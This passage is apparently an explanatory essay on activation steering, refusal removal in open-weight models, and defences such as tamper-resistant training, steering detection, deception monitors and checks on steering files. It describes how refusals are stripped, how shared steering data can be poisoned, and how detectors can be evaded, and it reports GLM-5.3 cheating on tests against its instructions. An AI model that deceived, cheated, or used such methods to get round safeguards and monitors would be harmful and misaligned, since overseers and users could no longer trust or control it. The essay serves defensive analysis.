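Garcia and colleagues' figures also suggest that the effort of altering a model isn't what limits misuse. In late 2025 a new tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of original altered models rose from about 89 to 338 a month. But the number of applications built on such models had started to climb months earlier, when the models became easier to install. Steering is harder to install than an altered model, because a vector needs extra code inside the running model, while an altered copy works in ordinary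 software.

Research on activations has already made open-weight models easier to misuse, but through the refusal direction rather than vectors for traits such as deception. The three techniques that Garcia and colleagues describe are suppressing refusal directions, further training and merging models, none of which adds a trait vector. If "steering" includes any change guided by a model's activations, Bas and Novak warned of something that had already happened. There is much less sign that attackers want steering in the narrower sense of amplifying hallucination, deception or power-seeking.

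Instead of steering a model towards a trait, someone could prompt an altered copy that no longer refuses requests. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on models whose safety training was intact, but they didn't test a copy without refusals. Such a copy might follow an instruction to deceive much more readily, which would reduce steering's advantage over prompting.

### Who wants a model that lies?

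A person who removes a model's refusals usually wants better help from it, and any victims are people other than the user. Someone writing malware, for example, wants code that runs, so a hallucination vector would make the model less useful to them. The two changes serve opposite purposes, which is obscured by calling both "unaligning" a model. Amplified hallucination or deception mostly harms people who rely on a model that someone else has altered.

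**Fraud and propaganda.** A propagandist who wants to blame a power cut on a particular minister needs a model that will write that article. A hallucination vector wouldn't reliably produce it, because a hallucinating model might blame the weather in one draft and a foreign army in the next. A deception vector isn't necessary, because a model that writes a false article on request is obeying its user rather than deceiving them. In Luikham's experiment, a plain instruction to fabricate worked better than either vector.

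Steering could be more useful in a long conversation, such as a romance scam. A model that is only prompted to deceive might drop its role or become openly aggressive, as many models did in Yi and colleagues' tests. But a scammer also needs every reply to be fluent and relevant, and strong steering makes replies less so.

Plenty of public evidence shows that people build harmful tools on altered models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. They classified 411 of these (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were made for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent of the total. These are counts of software, not crimes, and many of the tools may have had few users.

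Suppose a shop downloads a customer-service model from a stranger who has altered it to invent refund rules. The shop doesn't want this trait, and it won't find an instruction to lie in the prompt. Amplified hallucination or deception could do the most harm in this case, and it would hurt both the shop and its customers.

Many people already depend on strangers to package their models. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues found. Their study gives no evidence that these accounts tampered with a model's honesty, but it shows how widely one dishonest packager's work could spread.

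Even so, fine-tuning would often suit a saboteur better, because a fine-tuned model can lie about one company and answer everything else normally. A constant steering vector affects every answer, which makes it easier to notice. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can tamper with shared steering data so that a vector a developer uses in good faith for a harmless purpose also weakens the model's safeguards.

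Power-seeking matters mainly in models that can act as agents, but few attackers would want it. A criminal who sends an agent into a company's network wants it to follow orders, and an agent that pursues its own influence or resists correction is harder to control.

Steering could also make the agent worse at its job, and a loss of quality that is barely noticeable in a single answer can make a long task much more likely to fail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got as far as a leading closed model from seven months earlier. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step would have a chance of 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, of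 completing all 32. If steering lowered the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing would fall to about 3 per cent.

Power-seeking would be more dangerous in an agent that somebody had tampered with and passed on, because the agent would gain access inside its user's own systems. Steered power-seeking would also be hard to tell apart from misconduct by an unsteered model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions without being steered to do so.

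No publicly documented fraud, propaganda campaign or cyberattack seems to have involved a trait vector. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because text from a steered model looks much like text from a prompted one, and investigators rarely see the software that produced it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An altered model can only be as dangerous as its capabilities allow, and the best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that the gap was less than a year and shrinking. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

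The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model, released in June 2026, to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber capabilities. Press coverage at the time was more favourable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to newer closed models on agent tasks, at about half the running cost.

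Newer open-weight models have since overtaken GLM-5.2. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was better at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Vonk reports that by September CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best US models.

The size of the gap also depends on how testers count success. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. On the same benchmark, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1 per cent and the best US model at 100 per cent. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

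These results mean that altered copies are more dangerous, because a model without refusals can now help with attacks that few models of any kind could manage a year ago. They are weaker evidence about trait steering, which researchers have mostly tested on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. A vector that works on Llama 3.1 8B may or may not have an equivalent in a model forty times the size.

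### The dispute over open weights

Bas and Novak advise securing a model's weights and access to its activations. This is impossible once a model's weights have been released, because anyone who has them can compute the activations. In practice, the advice would mean either withholding the weights of new models or limiting hosted services that let customers steer models.

People who favour withholding model weights mostly rely on arguments other than how easily models can be steered. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who urges caution, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Anthropic can screen requests to its closed models and shut down accounts, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. AISI likewise warns that releasing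 the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also warned about open models with advanced cyber skills (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Others want conditions on release rather than a ban. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, recommends testing before release how well a model resists having its refusals removed, and placing obligations on companies that host models. The US government's voluntary pre-release checks don't cover open models, according to 商傳媒.

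Supporters of openness argue that closed models put too much power in a few companies' hands. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing that concentration the clearest argument for open models. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai says that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to those a closed developer selects. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. AISI adds that open models let people keep their data private and that they make some kinds of safety research possible. Steering research is one of these kinds, since Bas and Novak, Luikham, and Li and Kasneci all needed access to a model's activations.

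The record since GLM-5.3's release gives this side some support. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for a ban is weaker because no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its weights became available. But a month is a short time to plan an attack, discover it and trace it to a particular model. Both sides also have money at stake. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits from the view that closed models are safer, and Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia is the buyer of Hugging Face, which hosts the altered copies.

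Trait steering hardly affects this dispute. The case for withholding weights depends on how capable the models are and how easily people can remove their refusals, and it would be almost as strong if nobody had ever used a steering vector to amplify deception. The benefits of openness don't depend on steering either. The fifty-behaviour study therefore gives neither supporters nor opponents of releasing GLM-5.3 much reason to change their minds.

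The study matters more for hosted services that let customers add their own vectors, because steering could let a customer get outputs that the provider's other controls were meant to prevent. But the provider can see which vectors a customer uses and can withdraw access after abuse, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. So a developer could reasonably keep its weights private and still let researchers work with the activations.

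## What protects against harmful steering?

The available protections depend on who controls the computer that runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can delete a filter or monitor as easily as they can add a steering vector. That person can be limited only by what training has built into the weights and by the developer's earlier decision about releasing them. A company that runs somebody else's model can do more, because it can watch the model's activations, correct them, and test a model or steering file before relying on it.

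### Training a model to resist tampering

Most research on tamper resistance tries to make refusals survive changes to the weights. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Another, SEAM, trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities.

These defences usually fail much sooner than their developers' results suggest. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defence in outside tests lasted only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

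*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had been hardened against it. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and an attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. TAR, one of the hardening methods, lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

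Defences against fine-tuning also do little to stop attacks that need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such attacks raised success rates on models with these defences from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, and that a new training method reduced those rates by only 10 to 20 per cent.

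Other methods try to make refusal depend less on one direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly removes the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it, and reports that the model's refusals held up against five ways of finding that direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can weaken attacks on the direction. *TamperBench* included neither method, so it is unclear how well they would withstand a determined outside attack.

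Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that tampering can recover less of it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined a model whose developers had filtered out hazardous biology. After the same amount of fine-tuning, it answered 45.3 per cent of new questions correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for an unfiltered version. An easy change to the filtered model, which didn't alter its outputs before fine-tuning, raised its result after fine-tuning to 54.0 per cent. More than half of the apparent protection had therefore come from the model being harder to train, rather than from missing knowledge. Each test was run only three times, so the remaining gap may be partly noise.

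Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole scientific fields can give lasting protection, but filtering for tendencies such as toxicity does not. Deception and power-seeking are also tendencies, and a model that had never read about deception would struggle to follow a novel or recognise fraud. No published work has tested any of these defences against a deception or power-seeking vector, so even a model that kept refusing harmful requests might be easy to steer towards lying.

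The remaining safeguard is limiting the release of the weights, which is also the subject of a wider dispute about openness. Withholding them prevents outsiders from steering their own copies. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer first gives a small group access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still withdraw the model. This can reveal a problem in time, but it offers no protection after the full release. A developer could instead keep some layers on its own servers, although users could presumably still steer the layers they held.

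### Models that notice steering

A model that could detect steering might be able to warn its operator or ignore the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. The training used 500 concepts, along with random vectors and unsteered examples so that the models wouldn't learn to report steering every time. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the vectors, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time. It raised no false alarms on unsteered inputs. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3 per cent of the vectors after training.

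The trained models learned to detect certain kinds of vector rather than steering in general. Gemma 2 9B was good at detecting vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as difference-of-averages vectors for the same concepts, but it detected between 1 and 9 per cent of those built by methods that gave quite different directions. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by building the vector differently. The concepts tested were also things like "London", which may be easier to detect than a tendency to deceive.

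Noticing a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions, and every one gave the wrong answer more often after the training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards. The trained models would therefore be more useful to someone spreading false information.

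The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B answered 23 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 1 per cent before the training. With a vector that encouraged compliance, its rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original model's at every strength tested. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning in general, which often weakens refusals even when the examples are harmless. In principle, developers could restore the refusals with more safety training, but the researchers didn't test whether the model could still detect steering afterwards.

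Steering awareness could still help an operator check a model they didn't build. It doesn't protect against an attacker who runs the model, because the attacker can ignore the warning.

### Can a model recover from steering?

Some models occasionally correct themselves while a steering vector is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. It restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of its answers, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. A prompt telling Llama to stop if it noticed it was going off topic raised its rate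 to 14.8 per cent.

The model seems to notice that it has gone off topic largely by reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and its corrections nearly always succeeded. Self-correction probably protects less against deception, because a fluent lie that answers the question gives the model much less to notice than a digression about body positions. An attacker also controls the prompt and wouldn't ask the model to check itself.

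The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering could eventually fail as models get better at correcting themselves. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but weak enough that the model stays coherent. If that range narrowed as models improved, eventually no strength would work.

The author tested this by trying to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, was an owl. The steering vector came from a single pair of sentences, and the author used five programming questions to measure how much steering damaged the models' abilities. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still programming fairly well, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave it. The author tried two more questions on only the three smallest models, and the usable range of steering strengths again shrank as model size increased.

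This is weak evidence that steering in general will fail. It covers three facts, one family of models and the simplest method, and the author suspects that large models mostly resisted because they store facts more redundantly. Commenters suggested steering at more layers, and one reported that a different method showed no clear loss of effect as Gemma models grew to 12 billion parameters. Larger models have also responded strongly in better experiments. Luikham's vectors made a 70-billion-parameter Llama contradict facts in its prompt, and Llama 3.3 70B responds well to steering towards honesty, even though it sometimes recovers from irrelevant steering.

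If models did learn to resist steering, they might resist helpful vectors as well as harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't tell the two apart. Operators would then lose one of their ways of correcting a model.

### A trait's direction as an alarm

An operator can use a direction that separates honest from deceptive text to monitor a model as well as to steer it. Suppose a model has two activations per token, which average (3, 0) over deceptive answers and (1, 2) over honest ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 3 for the deceptive average and −1 for the honest one. The operator could set an alarm for scores above 1, halfway between the two. A token at (2.5, 0.5) scores 2 and sets it off, while one at (1.5, 1.5) scores 0 and doesn't. In a real model, the calculation uses thousands of numbers but is otherwise the same, and it adds almost nothing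 to the computation needed to run the model.

An alarm like this works best against constant steering. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers will produce 90 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, which may be too many to investigate. But if somebody has altered the model to deceive in nearly every answer, the share of answers flagged will jump from about 2 per cent to about 90 per cent, which would be hard to miss. A model altered to lie only about one company would be much harder to catch.

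The alarm can also miss deception that works through a different direction, just as Kelkar and colleagues' character vectors reduced sycophancy without relying on the sycophancy direction. An operator would also have to monitor the whole answer, because Luikham's classifiers detected uninstructed deception reliably only once the answer had begun.

### Steering back towards honesty

An operator can also use the direction to correct the model automatically. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests three ways to do this, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. To find the honesty direction, the researchers gave the model 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it.

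One method adds the same vector to every token. The other two change a token only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary like the alarm threshold. The target method moves such a token to a fixed point on the honest side, while the mirror method moves it further the more dishonest it looks. If the boundary were at 0, a simple reflection would move −2 to 2 and −0.1 to 0.1, and leave 3 unchanged.

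On 112 new scenarios, a judge model rated the answers for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100:

| Instruction and steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 |
| Told to deflect, same vector at every token | 75 | 89 |
| Told to deflect, target method | 77 | 87 |
| Told to deflect, mirror method | 62 | 89 |

Steering recovered between about half and three quarters of the lost honesty, but lowered coherence by five to seven points compared with the unsteered model that had been told to deflect. Steering only the answer and not the prompt worked much less well, with honesty scores of 38 to 42.

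The researchers then used the same honesty direction on dishonesty from other sources. They applied it on MASK, which tests whether a model will state something it doesn't believe when a prompt pushes it to, and in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the rest of the crew. In the game, the researchers steered only the impostors.

| Source of dishonesty | Measure | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
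|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Weights, after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | MASK honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Incentives, in *Among Us* | Games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |

The result for altered weights is the most relevant to someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger. The vector came from the original model but still worked after fine-tuning, so an operator could compute it from a trusted copy and use it on a suspect one. The steered model also scored well above the original model's 56.3 per cent, which suggests that the vector adds honesty in general and doesn't just undo the fine-tuning. The game result is harder to interpret, because an impostor could also lose more often by playing worse.

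The corrections can reduce performance in ways that coherence scores don't fully show. Adding the same vector everywhere lowered performance on all three tests of general ability. The target method also lowered Llama's performance, because many ordinary questions produced activations near the honesty boundary or on the wrong side of it. An alarm set at that boundary would presumably go off on many of the same questions. The mirror method preserved the model's abilities best but recovered less honesty.

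Honesty steering wouldn't stop every hallucination, because it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. An honest agent could also still seek power openly. The study didn't test honesty steering on a model that someone else was steering towards deception. Operators should also check whether it weakens refusals, because steering against hallucination did so in one of Siu and colleagues' tests.

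### What testing with prompts can miss

Developers usually test a model by giving it prompts and reading the answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce exactly.

Steering a model almost certainly puts it in a state that no prompt could produce. Suppose a model's state were a single number, and its only three possible prompts gave 1.3, 2.7 and 4.1. Adding 0.4 would give 1.7, 3.1 and 4.5, none of which matches an original value. A real model has a vast number of possible prompts, but their states are still separate points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions, so a random shift has zero chance of moving one point exactly onto another. Steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so they aren't random, but Mishra and colleagues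 proved that the result still holds for almost any set of parameters. Even if someone designed a vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the two states would almost certainly differ at the next.

They also looked for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations every time, but failed at the first token when the activations were steered. The closest prompt it found was usually the original, which produced an unsteered answer.

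The proof is limited because it rules out only exact matches between steered activations and those a prompt produces. Even a tiny, harmless change to the activations would put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could produce a state close enough to cause the same behaviour. Prompts can also cause the same behaviour through different activations. When the researchers filled the prompt with dozens of harmful answers, a model began to comply, although its activations moved further from the steered ones.

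Their test of a hardened model is more useful in practice. The developers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to refuse even when its activations were disturbed. On 572 harmful requests, one simple jailbreak prompt worked 93 per cent of the time on the ordinary version and never on the hardened one. Steering worked on the hardened version 91 per cent of the time. The researchers counted successes by searching the answers for certain phrases, so some of the answers counted may have been useless to an attacker. Even so, anyone who tested the hardened model only with that prompt would have badly misjudged how it behaves when steered.

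A developer planning to release a model's weights should therefore test it with steering and fine-tuning as well as prompts. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. Such tests can inform the decision to release, but they don't make the model harder to alter. If people can use a model only by typing, a failure under steering doesn't show that a user could cause it.

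### Checking a steering file

Operators who download steering vectors need to check those too. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tampered with the example texts used to compute harmless vectors and found that the usual checks miss the tampering. The altered vectors still had their labeled effects, such as making a model write in Spanish or in lowercase. Recalculating a vector from its texts doesn't reveal the tampering either, because the attacker has changed the texts. A language model asked to look for suspicious texts flagged only 17 of 960.

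The tampering did show up when the researchers tested the vectors on harmful requests. Models steered with the tampered vectors answered between 20 and 55 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 11 per cent for the original vectors in seven of the eight cases. An operator can also measure how far a vector points away from refusal and remove that part, which on average undid about 82 per cent of the increase in harmful requests answered. When the researchers limited the attack to vectors that would pass such a check, it lost nearly all its effect, but they tried this on only one model and one kind of vector.

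These checks test only for weakened refusals. A vector advertised as making answers friendlier could also make them less honest without affecting refusals, and an operator would discover this only by testing for honesty. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) examines a similar threat, in which a shared vector works as advertised but also serves somebody's commercial interests.

Loading a steering vector file can be dangerous even if no one uses the vector. Many shared vectors come in Python's pickle format, which allows a malicious file to run its maker's code when a program loads it. Operators can easily avoid this risk by accepting only formats that can't contain anything but numbers, since a steering vector is just a list of numbers.
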